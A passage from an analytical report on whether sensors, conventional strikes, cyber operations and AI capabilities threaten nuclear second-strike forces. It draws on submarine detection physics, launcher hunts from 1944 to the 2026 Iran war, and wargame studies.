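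Several drones could take turns trailing a submarine, but they would have to share its position, and their signals could expose them. Surface drones can communicate by radio and are easier to refuel, but a defender can see them. Stefanick thinks underwater drones are unlikely to trail missile submarines reliably over the next decade or two, partly because they would struggle to navigate around reefs, nets and ice on their own. AI could make that navigation easier sooner than he expects. Better software would not increase a small drone's battery capacity, but pimpale suggests that small nuclear power sources might solve that problem.

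**Magnetic and quantum sensors.** A steel submarine slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. The Canadian company CAE claims that its detector, which the US Navy is due to install on helicopters, can sense a submarine within 1.2 kilometres. In *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, Coy (2025) expects improvement to be gradual, partly because the device already uses quantum effects.

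The magnetic distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so a detector ten times as sensitive reaches only about 2.2 times as far. Coy calculated that superconducting sensors like those that record brain activity in hospitals could in theory detect a submarine at most about 10 kilometres away, in a setting with little magnetic noise. When researchers tested one from an aircraft, random fluctuations of about 0.01 nanotesla remained after filtering. By Coy's formula, the submarine's signal falls to that level at about 2.7 kilometres.

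Coy estimates that making the oceans transparent would take about 1 million floating detectors, even if each had a range of 10 kilometres. That many would cover most of the world's ocean, but an attacker may not need to cover so much. For a patrol area of 20 million square kilometres, about 64,000 detectors would be enough if their coverage didn't overlap. With a range of 2.7 kilometres, the same area would take almost 900,000.

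Chinese researchers have tested a quantum sensor mounted on a drone, according to 19FortyFive, a defence news site. The report shows that the sensor works outside a laboratory, but doesn't give a range for detecting submarines. Quantum radar is a separate technology. CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* advises scepticism towards claims that it will be a "submarine killer", because its range will be short and noise will interfere with it.

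**Radar in space.** A moving submarine leaves a wake that can reach the surface, where satellite radar may detect it. Stefanick quotes a Chinese simulation study in which the chance of detection fell sharply if the submarine was slow or deep, or if the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually slow and deep. Stefanick found no evidence that radar satellites could detect them reliably with few false alarms, though radar on aircraft may work against faster submarines in shallow water.

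A laser can detect a submarine directly, even a stationary one, if it is shallow enough. Stefanick estimates that a satellite would need to fire about 2,000 pulses a second, using roughly 2 kilowatts of laser power, and that any object 10 metres across could cause a false alarm. Clouds block the light, and they cover the Taiwan Strait 50 to almost 80 percent of the time. pimpale replies that an attacker could wait for clear weather, but if eight submarines were far apart and each had clear skies half the time, all eight would have clear skies at once for only about 34 hours a year.

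### Gottemoeller's warning and its critics

Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, gave a much more worrying forecast in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021). She argued that sensors everywhere, combined with AI analysis, could make mobile missiles and submarines vulnerable in 20 to 25 years. She expected the leading nuclear powers to keep up with one another in sensing, so all would lose the ability to hide their forces at about the same time. She called this "transparency parity" and thought it might be stable, although every country would have to keep its forces on high alert.

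Her case is stronger for trucks than for submarines. She had long doubted that anyone could make the seas transparent, but wrote that quantum sensing had led her to "wonder" whether it was possible. Coy's thesis weakens this part of her case, because a submarine's magnetic signal fades quickly. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, and Sanchez considers a threat to them highly unlikely in the coming decades.

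*Transparent Oceans?*, from the Australian National University, looks further ahead, to the 2050s. It concludes that the oceans will probably become broadly transparent and that hiding in them may become impossible. Because it examines broad fields of science instead of particular devices, its forecast allows for discoveries that the sceptics' calculations leave out, but is also harder to test.

The shortest timetable comes from pimpale, who thinks a country with a large lead in AI could build a system to find submarines in two to four years. A new submarine would take at least five to seven years, so the defender might not adapt in time. He concedes that no single sensor would be enough and that mass production might not speed up as much as research. He also hopes for detectors of neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits and that pass through any amount of water. But their flow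 weakens with the square of the distance, so a detector 10 kilometres from a reactor would receive 1/250,000 as many as one at 20 metres.

AI could shorten the time needed to design sensors and combine their data, so forecasts based on the past pace of military research may underestimate how quickly progress will come. But AI can't change how fast a magnetic field fades with distance or make clouds transparent. Press's objection to judging sensors one at a time still applies, and it is most persuasive when the hunter already knows roughly where to start looking.

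### Why the answer differs by country

Sanchez is reassuring only about submarine forces that can survive today. Governments don't publish how noisy their submarines are, but their patrol areas and missile ranges differ widely.

American submarines are the safest. The Ohio class is probably the quietest in the world, and its Trident missiles can fly about 12,000 kilometres, so the boats can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. China is building a five-layer sensor network from the seabed to space, according to Graham and Singer in *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, and it practised hunting submarines with Russia in August 2025. The network covers the western Pacific, where American missile submarines don't need to go. An attacker would also have to find every boat, because even one can carry 20 missiles. If it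 could track each of eight submarines 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would know where all eight were only 43 percent of the time.

Russia's newer Borei class may be almost as quiet as American submarines. Russia keeps its ballistic missile submarines mainly in the Barents and Kara seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, where its ships, aircraft and seabed sensors can threaten forces hunting them. Noise in the Barents Sea has recently risen by about 10 decibels a decade as shipping has increased, making passive sonar less effective. The United States also has fewer attack submarines, with 50 in 2022, down from 96 in 1985. Clark and Walton, in *Fighting into the Bastions* (2023), expect better active sonars to force American attack submarines to rely more on jamming and deception.

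It is harder to judge how easily China's submarines can be found. In 2009 US naval intelligence rated the Jin class as easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines. In 2018, however, a retired US naval intelligence officer told Congress that Chinese missile submarines weren't loud enough for the navy to be highly certain of finding them in a crisis. American specialists now think China is close to building world-class nuclear submarines, and Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, calls its undersea naval build-up arguably the most consequential since the Cold War. The missile submarines probably patrol in the South China Sea and other waters near home, where China can protect them but the search area is small. According to Warrior Maven's *Navy builds stealthiest nuclear armed sub ever to counter new threats*, the newer JL-3 missile can reach more of the United States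 than its predecessor. The submarines therefore have less need to pass through the straits that American and Japanese sensors monitor.

Britain and France have quiet submarines and long-range missiles, but each normally has only one missile submarine at sea. An attacker that could follow that submarine from port would have only one target to track. Britain has no nuclear weapons besides its submarine-launched missiles, while France also has nuclear missiles carried by aircraft.

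India's position is closer to that of the early Soviet fleet. India's first submarine-launched missile, the K-15, has a range of only about 750 kilometres, so a boat must come close to an enemy's coast to use it. The newer K-4 can fly about 3,500 kilometres but can reach Beijing only from the northern end of the Bay of Bengal.

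## What did the wars of 2025 and 2026 show about attacks on launchers and bombers?

Calculations about sensors and warheads leave out much of what happens in a war, such as pilots who bomb decoys and crews who refuse to leave their tunnels. Nobody has tried to disarm a nuclear power, but air forces have hunted missile launchers several times since 1943, and in June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers that belong to Russia's nuclear force.

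### The V-weapon and Scud hunts

In 1943 the Allies began bombing launch sites for the V-1, a German flying bomb. *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, by the blogger secretaryrofdefenserock, describes the campaign using official surveys and a 1996 study by Colonel Mark Kipphut. Photographs revealed 96 large fixed sites in France, and the bombing was so effective that German crews used no more than two of them. The Germans then switched to small, camouflaged sites that needed little construction. In the summer of 1944 the Allies flew thousands of sorties against more than 250 targets, but the Germans averaged just over 80 launches a day. The launches stopped only when Allied troops overran the sites.

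The Allies flew about 69,000 sorties against V-weapons in all. Kipphut still considers the first phase a qualified success because it delayed the German attacks by three to six months, so the Normandy landings could go ahead before the weapons were ready.

The hunt for Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991 went much the same way. The US-led coalition destroyed or neutralized 64 fixed launch positions in the first days, but Iraq never tried to use them. It fired instead from about 36 mobile launchers, which it protected with decoys. In a test before the war, American aircrews who had a launcher's exact coordinates still had less than a 50 percent chance of finding it. During the war, pilots saw 42 Scud launches but managed to attack the launch site after only eight. Coalition forces reported destroying about 100 mobile launchers, nearly three times as many as Iraq had. The US Defense Intelligence Agency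 later could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any.

Iraq's daily rate of fire fell by 73 percent anyway, from 49 missiles in the first ten days to 39 in the next 30. The official US survey attributed the drop to disruption, since aircraft threatened the crews and cut the roads between storage sites and launch areas. The rate recovered in the last two weeks. A country can therefore fire far fewer missiles while keeping most or all of its launchers.

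### Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025

Iran kept most of its missiles in "missile cities", networks of tunnels too deep for Israeli bombs to reach. The launch trucks had to come out to fire, so Israel could attack them and the tunnel entrances.

Israel prepared for this long in advance. According to ProPublica, about 70 commandos recruited from Iran and neighbouring countries used drones and missiles to attack air defences and missile launchers in the first hours. About 200 fighter aircraft struck more than 100 targets in the opening attacks on 13 June. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) reports that armed drones stayed over the relevant parts of Iran throughout the war and found some launchers shortly before they were due to fire.

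Iran had reportedly planned to respond with about 1,000 missiles at once. Its first large attack came 16 hours late, and it fired only about 200 missiles that night, according to Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle's *The 12 Day War, Part II* (2025), a blog post on the performance of Iran's missile force. Two nights later it fired about 65. Blocked tunnels were one reason, but Israel had also killed the missile force's commanders in a bunker and struck its communications, so the surviving bases struggled to coordinate.

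On 16 June the Israeli military claimed to have destroyed more than 120 launchers, a third of Iran's total (IDF 2025). Israeli officials later told ProPublica that the figure for the whole war was 80 percent. If 120 was a third, Iran started with about 360 launchers, and losing 80 percent would have left about 70. But estimates from the next war, eight months later, put Iran's total at 400 to 440. Either Iran built or recovered more than 320 launchers in that time, or the 80 percent included many that were only damaged or trapped.

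The best evidence about AI in this campaign concerns its use in targeting people and fixed sites. An Israeli intelligence officer said that AI helped staff sift large amounts of data when choosing individuals and places to attack, according to Euronews' *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack* (2025). The officer's own task was to list Iranian generals, including where they worked and spent their free time. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion* (2025) praises AI only in general terms, but gives figures for the drones, which carried out over 500 attacks inside Iran, and the satellites, which took more than 12,000 images of the country. AI probably helped people search those images, but it may have mattered less than spies and drones overhead.

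### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

In the same month, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases in an operation called Spider Web. Ukraine's security service spent 18 months preparing. It hid small drones in cargo trucks and drove the trucks close to the bases, one of which was in the Amur region on the Chinese border. Operatives then launched the drones remotely through Russia's mobile phone network.

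Estimates of Russia's losses vary widely. Ukraine said its drones hit 41 aircraft and destroyed at least ten bombers. Ukrainian officials also said the drones destroyed or damaged nearly a third of Russia's strategic bombers, while experts cited by CSIS put the share at up to 70 percent of those in working order.

Much of this gap comes from what each figure counts. If about 40 aircraft made up a third of the fleet, Russia had roughly 120 bombers. If they made up 70 percent of the working bombers, only about 57 could fly. Ten destroyed bombers would be 8 percent of the whole fleet or 18 percent of the working bombers. These numbers are rough because some of the 41 aircraft were not bombers, and they all depend on Ukraine's count.

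AI may have helped steer some of the drones, but Ukraine didn't need it to find the bombers, which stood in the open at known bases. The attack therefore provides little evidence about whether sensors can find hidden weapons. But it shows that a country can damage part of a nuclear force with cheap conventional weapons if it can get them close enough.

### The launcher hunt of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Four days later General Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iranian ballistic missile fire had fallen by 86 percent, according to CSIS's *Epic Fury* (2026). The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* gives the US figure as almost 90 percent in the first four days. Iran fired as many as 165 ballistic missiles at the United Arab Emirates on the first day and seven on 5 March.

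The same article describes how the hunt for launchers worked. A crew spent an hour or more underground preparing the missile, then drove out and could fire from a prepared site in as little as ten minutes. Setting up on a roadside or in a field could add 30 minutes. Satellites detected the heat of the launch and passed the location to drones and aircraft already overhead. Israel and the United States also appeared to leave some tunnel entrances open so that crews would have to use exits the attackers were watching.

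Iran adapted by scattering launchers in barns, in thickets and under bridges. But trucks still had to bring them new missiles, and the trucks could reveal the launchers' locations.

Early estimates of Iran's launcher losses were high. On 5 March, JINSA (2026), an American think tank that favours close military ties with Israel, estimated that Iran had lost 75 percent of its 400 launchers. Six days later, Israel's chief of staff put the loss at two-thirds (Vilches Arguello, *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses*, 2026). That was only slightly more than the 60 percent Israel had reported a week earlier, and two Western estimates were also 60 percent (The Express Tribune, *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes*, 2026). Iran was still firing about 21 ballistic missiles a day at Gulf targets.

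By early April, US intelligence thought about half the launchers were intact, while Israeli officials thought only 20 to 25 percent still worked. The Soufan Center (2026) notes that the two countries' agencies apparently used different criteria.

A ceasefire stopped the fighting on 7 April. In May a US official said that Iran still had about 75 percent of its prewar mobile launchers and 70 percent of its missiles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months*. The official also said that Iran had reopened almost all its underground storage sites. President Trump said that Iran probably had 18 or 19 percent of its missiles left. Later that month FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that Iran had lost about half its launchers.

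In November US officials estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*. Another estimate reported that month put Iran's production capacity at about 50 ballistic missiles a month. Neither estimate shows how many launchers Iran had.

### What AI did in the 2026 hunt

There is more evidence of AI in this hunt than in the previous year's. Ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield* reports that Israel's air force used a system called Tashan to identify launchers in Iran, Lebanon and Yemen immediately after they fired. This speeds up the find and fix steps of the kill chain and can prevent further attacks from the same launcher. But it would come too late in a disarming strike, which has to destroy missiles before they are launched.

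Finding launchers before they fire is harder. A drone might film a concealed launcher for only one minute in a ten-hour flight, and a person watching the screen could easily miss it. Ynet's *The bots struck at dawn* describes SkEye, a camera system that the Israeli company Elbit makes for large drones. It covers up to 80 square kilometres at once, and its software flags events such as preparations for a launch. Analysts can also play the recording backwards to see where a truck came from, which may lead them to its hiding place.

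Elbit has a product to sell, so its claims need some caution, but this is a plausible use for AI. The drones would still have to look in the right place. Iran covers about 1.6 million square kilometres, so watching all of it at once would take some 20,000 of them. At the speed assumed earlier, a truck that has been out of sight for only ten minutes could be anywhere within 140 square kilometres, an area too large for one camera to cover. The Israeli and American drones had much less ground to watch when they could wait outside a known tunnel.

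AI also sped up the planning. Colonel Rotem Beshi, who heads the Israeli military's AI unit, said a system called LOCHEM cut the time needed to gather data for strike decisions from several days to hours or even minutes, according to All Israel News' *AI boosted Israeli Air Force capabilities during Iran war*. The author Amir Husain told Fortune (2026) that AI was helping the American side interpret satellite and electronic data. None of these accounts gives the number of launchers that software found and people would have missed, so how much AI contributed is unknown.

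Missile expert Fabian Hoffmann, writing for CEPA, says the 2025 campaign was arguably the first to hit mobile launchers on a large scale, and that the attackers were repeating this success in 2026. He credits continuous drone surveillance, prewar intelligence on bases and routes, and Iran's decision to store so much underground. The coalition in the 1991 Gulf War had none of these advantages to the same degree.

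### How the estimates could differ so much

It seems impossible for Iran to lose two-thirds of its launchers by mid-March and still have three-quarters of them in May. But "lost" can mean several things. A bomb may destroy a launcher, damage it or bury the tunnel entrance in front of it. The crew of an undamaged launcher may also hide it and wait. The following invented example divides 420 launchers into these groups:

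| Condition in March | Launchers | Could it fire in March? | Available in May? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In regular use | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden and silent | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| Trapped in a tunnel | 120 | No | Yes, after digging |
| Damaged | 60 | No | Yes, after repairs |
| Destroyed | 100 | No | No |

In this example, an analyst who counts every launcher that can't fire would report a loss of 280, or 67 percent. Only 40 launchers are in regular use, so launches would drop by about 90 percent if they fell in proportion. By May, Iran has 320 launchers again, or 76 percent of the original force. All three headline figures could therefore be roughly right, even though the attackers destroyed fewer than a quarter of the launchers.

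There is evidence for each of these groups, though not for the exact numbers. The Institute for the Study of War quoted an Israeli estimate that Israel had "destroyed or rendered combat ineffective" 260 to 290 of 410 to 440 launchers, a figure that combines at least two of the groups. Stewart, Ali and colleagues (2026) reported in *U.S. Can Only Confirm About a Third of Iran's Missile Arsenal Destroyed* that another third of the missiles were probably damaged or buried. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment thought that crews might be holding launchers back while Iran relied more on drones. The Institute for the Study of War also relayed reports that some missile troops were deserting or refusing orders, which could leave undamaged launchers with no one to fire them. The evidence for repairs is weaker, because the US official who described them in May was talking about missiles rather than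 launchers.

Mistakes could also explain some of the difference. Air forces have often overcounted, as the coalition did in Iraq. NATO claimed to have destroyed about a third of Serbia's armour in the 1999 Kosovo war, but its analysts later found fewer than 20 destroyed Serbian tanks. In 2026 Israel and the United States published dozens of videos of strikes on launchers, so they did destroy some. But their totals may include decoys or ordinary trucks. The May estimate could also be wrong. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, warned that such estimates can be of "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information".

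Iran reportedly started the war with about 2,500 ballistic missiles and had fired at least 789 by 13 March. Even if the attackers had destroyed none, that would leave 1,711, or 68 percent, so Iran could not have kept 70 percent of 2,500 in May unless it had replaced some. More likely, the 2,500 left out many short-range missiles. According to FDD, the Israeli military used that number only for missiles that could reach Israel, and JINSA counted short-range missiles separately.

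The 1991 Scud hunt produced no confirmed launcher kills from the air, whereas even the estimate most favourable to Iran implies that it lost about 100 launchers in 2026. The blogger secretaryrofdefenserock therefore goes too far in concluding from the May estimate that 2026 was a repeat of 1944 and 1991. But the blogger is right that nobody outside the governments involved knows how much of the bombing was aimed at launchers, so the figures can't show how efficient the hunt was.

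### What the hunts imply for nuclear forces

Israel and the United States wanted to reduce Iranian fire to a level their missile defences could handle. For that purpose, a launcher stuck in a tunnel for a week was almost as good as a destroyed one. A disarming strike is much harder, because it must put nearly every weapon out of action before the enemy can fire it.

Both campaigns fell far short of that standard. In 2025 Iran fired roughly 200 missiles on the first night, after a surprise attack had killed its commanders and blocked several major bases. Israel says it intercepted 86 percent of Iran's missiles over the whole war. At that rate, about 28 of the 200 would have got through, which would have been a catastrophe for Israel if they had carried nuclear warheads. Hoffmann estimates that Iran fired 600 to 700 ballistic missiles in the first six days of the 2026 war. Even by JINSA's figure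 for launcher losses, Iran would have had 100 launchers left.

The attackers also had advantages they couldn't expect against a major nuclear power. Israel lost no crewed aircraft in June 2025, partly because it had damaged Iran's air defences the year before. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* says that gaps between Iran's early-warning radars and its anti-aircraft missiles slowed its response. The paper considers a similar campaign against China's missiles infeasible.

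Yet a nuclear attacker would have options that Israel lacked. It could strike all the known bases within minutes using missiles, and a nuclear explosion could destroy launchers over several kilometres instead of one truck at a time. Iranian crews cleared their tunnel entrances in a few weeks, but a nuclear strike might do too much damage for that. The campaigns against Iran therefore don't show the most a nuclear strike could achieve, and are better evidence about conventional attacks on small nuclear powers with weak air defences.

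North Korea is the clearest example. Like Iran, it keeps missiles under mountains, and *Shallow Ramparts* judges its air defences to be as bad as Iran's or worse. Its leaders could conclude from Iran's experience that launchers should leave their bases early in a crisis. Leaving early would keep the launchers from being trapped behind blocked entrances, but would expose them to drones and satellites for longer. Unlike Iran, North Korea already has nuclear weapons, so an attacker would have to fear even a few surviving launchers.

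### Attacks on nuclear-armed states

Two other nuclear powers, India and Pakistan, fought a short conflict in May 2025. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack nuclear weapons-related infrastructure and provoke a nuclear response. He writes that India "launched such an attack" in that conflict, but doesn't name a site or give evidence that AI was involved.

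Other accounts are more cautious. An article in Foreign Affairs says that India struck at least 11 military sites, including Nur Khan airbase in Rawalpindi, next to the headquarters of the agency that oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Cronin, writing for the Hudson Institute, says only that India struck "near sensitive military infrastructure". The evidence that India struck close to a nuclear headquarters is therefore stronger than the evidence that it struck the nuclear force itself.

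The difference may have been hard to see from inside Pakistan. If missiles land beside a nuclear headquarters, its staff can't know whether the attacker was aiming at the runway or at them. Albertson, Amato and colleagues note in an Atlantic Council publication that Pakistan's prime minister called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which is in charge of the country's nuclear weapons. The meeting could have been a response to the strikes, a signal to India and the United States, or both.

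In 2021 Rose Gottemoeller worried that sensors would expose nuclear forces. Her 2026 Foreign Affairs article, *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, draws on these cases to raise a broader concern, that countries attack nuclear powers with conventional weapons because they don't expect a nuclear reply. Russia had stated in 2024 that an attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response, but after Spider Web it attacked Kyiv with 400 conventional drones and 40 conventional missiles. Iran fired at Israeli cities and, in March 2026, at the reactor in Dimona that produces plutonium for Israel's nuclear weapons, and Israel still made no nuclear threat.

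Gottemoeller accepts that nuclear weapons still restrain Russia and NATO from fighting each other directly, and that neither Russia nor the United States could disarm the other. Her cases therefore show that nuclear threats do not always deter conventional attacks, not that second-strike capability has failed. Ukraine damaged some of Russia's bombers, but Russia kept its land-based missiles and submarines.

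Her selection of cases may also make deterrence look weaker than it is. There is little public evidence of attacks that governments considered but rejected for fear of nuclear retaliation. Ukraine was also an unusual attacker, since Russia had already invaded it and was bombing its cities, so it had less to lose than a country at peace.

Still, Spider Web weakens the common assumption that conventional attackers will leave nuclear forces alone. Ukraine guessed correctly that Russia would hold back after losing some of its bombers. An attacker who expected the same restraint after hitting mobile missiles or a command post would take a much larger risk, because the victim might think a disarming strike had begun.

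## Can digital weapons disable a nuclear force or its command system?

A digital attack might stop a launch order from arriving while leaving every weapon intact. Its main target would be nuclear command and control, the warning sensors, communications and procedures that leaders use to order or withhold a nuclear attack. Hackers could threaten either of the two requirements that Hays (2026) describes for the American system in *On the Precipice*: the weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and nobody must be able to use them without that order.

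A digital attack is also more likely than a missile strike to disable either all of a country's launchers or none of them, because the launchers may all have the same software flaw.

### What an attacker could aim at

For most of the nuclear age, a country's missile warning depended on a few satellites, so losing even one or two could leave it almost unable to detect a launch. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) argues that hacking a single sensor now achieves little against a country like the United States, because it has many overlapping sensors and an attacker would need a different way into each type. The centres that process the data are more attractive targets because there are fewer of them. An attacker might shut one down briefly, but backup power and manual procedures should limit the damage.

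Schneider worries more about false data. If staff discover that some of their information is wrong, they may stop trusting any of it. AI could make this worse, because operators often can't tell how the software reached its conclusions and may not notice that someone has tampered with its inputs.

Command posts are the hardest targets to reach and, in Schneider's view, the most dangerous to lose. Their most secure links are cables, which an attacker can't tap without physical access. Satellite links are easier to disrupt because their ground stations don't move. According to Hays, the United States sends launch orders by several routes, including very-low-frequency radio from aircraft to submarines. Aircrews can also send launch commands to land-based missiles if the ground control centres fail. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to block every route to every surviving weapon.

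Hacking the weapons themselves is difficult because missiles, bombers and submarines use different software. But they may share a navigation system or a type of computer chip, and someone who tampered with that part in the factory could affect many weapons at once. Schneider thinks a state with this kind of access might be confident enough to strike first, but getting it would take years of planning. A country with only one kind of nuclear weapon, such as Britain, has less protection against a shared fault.

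### Old equipment and new connections

Some American equipment is hard to hack because it is old. One system that carries messages to US nuclear forces ran on an IBM computer from the 1970s, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site. The Washington Times (2019) reported that the Air Force had replaced the system's floppy disks with modern storage. The officer in charge still considered it secure because "you can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address" (the number that identifies a device on a network).

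Isolating a computer from the internet does not fully protect it. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reached machines that had no internet connection. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) notes that NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, has had false alarms from faulty computer parts and from a training tape loaded into the live system. NORAD recovered from these errors, but a hacker might be able to cause similar ones deliberately.

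The old equipment can't stay in service forever, because spare parts are hard to find. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) puts the cost of the American modernization effort that began in 2017 at over $77 billion. Newer networks can keep working after losing some of their sensors. But Hays sees a growing risk where old and new equipment meet, because a new digital part can expose an older system to malicious software or false signals. The US military also plans to keep humans in charge of nuclear orders while using AI to help commanders decide faster, which would give an attacker more software to deceive.

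In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay stresses how hard it would be to gain covert control of a nuclear command system remotely. An attacker would need to understand the equipment, the procedures and how crews respond to failures. The attacker also couldn't rehearse on the real system without risking discovery.

### Secrecy and bargaining

A digital weapon usually loses its value once the target learns about it. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers fixed the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. Threatening a digital attack therefore achieves little, because a vague threat sounds like a bluff and the enemy can use a detailed one to work out what to repair. Missiles, by contrast, remain nearly as useful after an enemy has seen them. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square, and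 the Americans still had no way to stop them all.

Gartzke and Lindsay argue that this secrecy is dangerous in a nuclear crisis because rivals can bargain more easily when they agree on how a war would end. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 units, and a war would do 10 units of damage to each. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects to gain 40 from a war, so both would accept any deal that gives each side more than 40. Now suppose one state secretly raises its chance of winning to 95 percent by hacking the other's command system. It will refuse anything below 85. Its rival doesn't know about the hack and still demands at least 40, so no deal can satisfy both. Revealing the hack would lower the rival's demands but also let it repair the system.

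A nuclear war would do far more than 10 units of damage, so the hacked state should prefer almost any deal to fighting. But it assumes its enemy is just as afraid, and may keep escalating because it expects the enemy to back down. The enemy sees no need to back down, because it thinks it has already blocked retaliation.

The outcome also depends on what the target finds out. Gartzke and Lindsay's predictions for a nuclear crisis are roughly as follows:

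| What the target detects | If there was no intrusion | If there was an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds. | War is more likely, because only the attacker knows that the balance has changed. |
| An intrusion it can't fix | Its rival can bluff. | The attacker can demand concessions for a short time. |
| An intrusion it believes it has fixed | A false alarm increases hostility. | The balance is restored, but hostility increases. |

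In the case in the middle row, the target might also fire its weapons for fear of losing them. Gartzke and Lindsay think the risk is greatest between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the strong state is better at hacking and the weak one is less likely to notice that it has been hacked.

A hack alone would not disarm a country for long, because the target would eventually restore its communications. The attacker would have to combine the hack with strikes on the weapons. Gartzke and Lindsay see a possible precedent in Canopy Wing, an alleged American Cold War programme. According to documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained, the programme included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to send false orders in computer-simulated voices.

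The argument is logically sound, but it depends on the attacker trusting a weapon that nobody has fully tested. If the harm from retaliation would be a thousand times the gain from the attack, as in the earlier example, the attacker would have to be more than 99.9 percent sure that the hack and the strikes would prevent retaliation. A careful leader is unlikely to be that sure, but people may be less careful in a crisis.

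### The wargames

Schneider and colleagues tested how people behave with such a weapon by running a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. The players included people with military, government, academic and business experience, and 71 percent were American. Over about three hours, each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear state in two crises. In the first, a neighbour with equal forces stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and claimed to rule it. In the second, the neighbour invaded and mobilized its nuclear forces.

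The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had an exploit, a tool that could break into the neighbour's nuclear command system and cut off its ability to launch. Others had a vulnerability, meaning that the neighbour had such a tool against them. The remaining teams had both or neither. The researchers described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical terms, telling teams that the attack would probably work but that nobody knew how long its effects would last.

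| Condition | Put nuclear forces on alert in first crisis | Used the exploit in second crisis | Used nuclear weapons in second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. Roughly nine did in the second, assuming each condition had about 29 teams. About six of those had only an exploit, and about three had both an exploit and a vulnerability. These numbers are too small to show whether a vulnerability made teams with an exploit more cautious about nuclear use. But if exploits made no difference, the chance that all nine teams would have one is about 1 in 500.

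The exploit also encouraged other attacks. In the second crisis, 43 teams planned counterforce attacks, and 39 of those plans included hacking the neighbour's command system. Nineteen of the 39 combined the hack with other counterforce attacks, such as air strikes. Just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans, although the researchers had told them they had no access to the neighbour's system. States may therefore find it hard to keep a promise not to attack each other's command systems.

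A vulnerability alone mostly made players more careful. Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60 percent said it encouraged nuclear restraint in the first crisis, and 48 percent in the second. But some vulnerable teams planned to automate launches or let lower-ranking commanders decide whether to launch, which would make accidental use more likely. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if an attack on the command system succeeded, even without a nuclear attack.

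These results support part of Gartzke and Lindsay's argument, since players with a secret advantage took more risks. But the teams had no live opponent, so the game couldn't test whether bargaining would fail. The vulnerable teams also knew about their weakness, whereas Gartzke and Lindsay worry most about a target that is unaware of its own. And the two states were equally strong, unlike the pairs of states they consider most dangerous.

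Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one is likely to be. Only 16 percent of the players said they had nuclear expertise, and real leaders would have far more to lose. Still, the players were strikingly overconfident, trusting the exploit more than they feared a vulnerability that the researchers described in almost the same words.

### AI hacking ability

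In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software.

The evidence of a jump in AI ability is clearer for writing exploits than for finding the flaws they use. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 tests, most of which measure exploit writing. On the combined score, Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a likely range of three to 13 months. In Anthropic's own tests, the model could often turn a flaw into a way to run any code on the target computer, which earlier models could rarely do.

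Progress in finding software flaws is harder to judge. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws recorded for 21 major organizations was 262 percent above its 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the AI model Mythos Preview, so organizations may have found more flaws because they searched more. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked.

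The UK government's AI Security Institute has also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. But the institute could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, according to the journalist Tom Quinn. Anthropic released a modestly better version, Mythos 5, in June, so these results are a minimum for what AI could do by late 2026.

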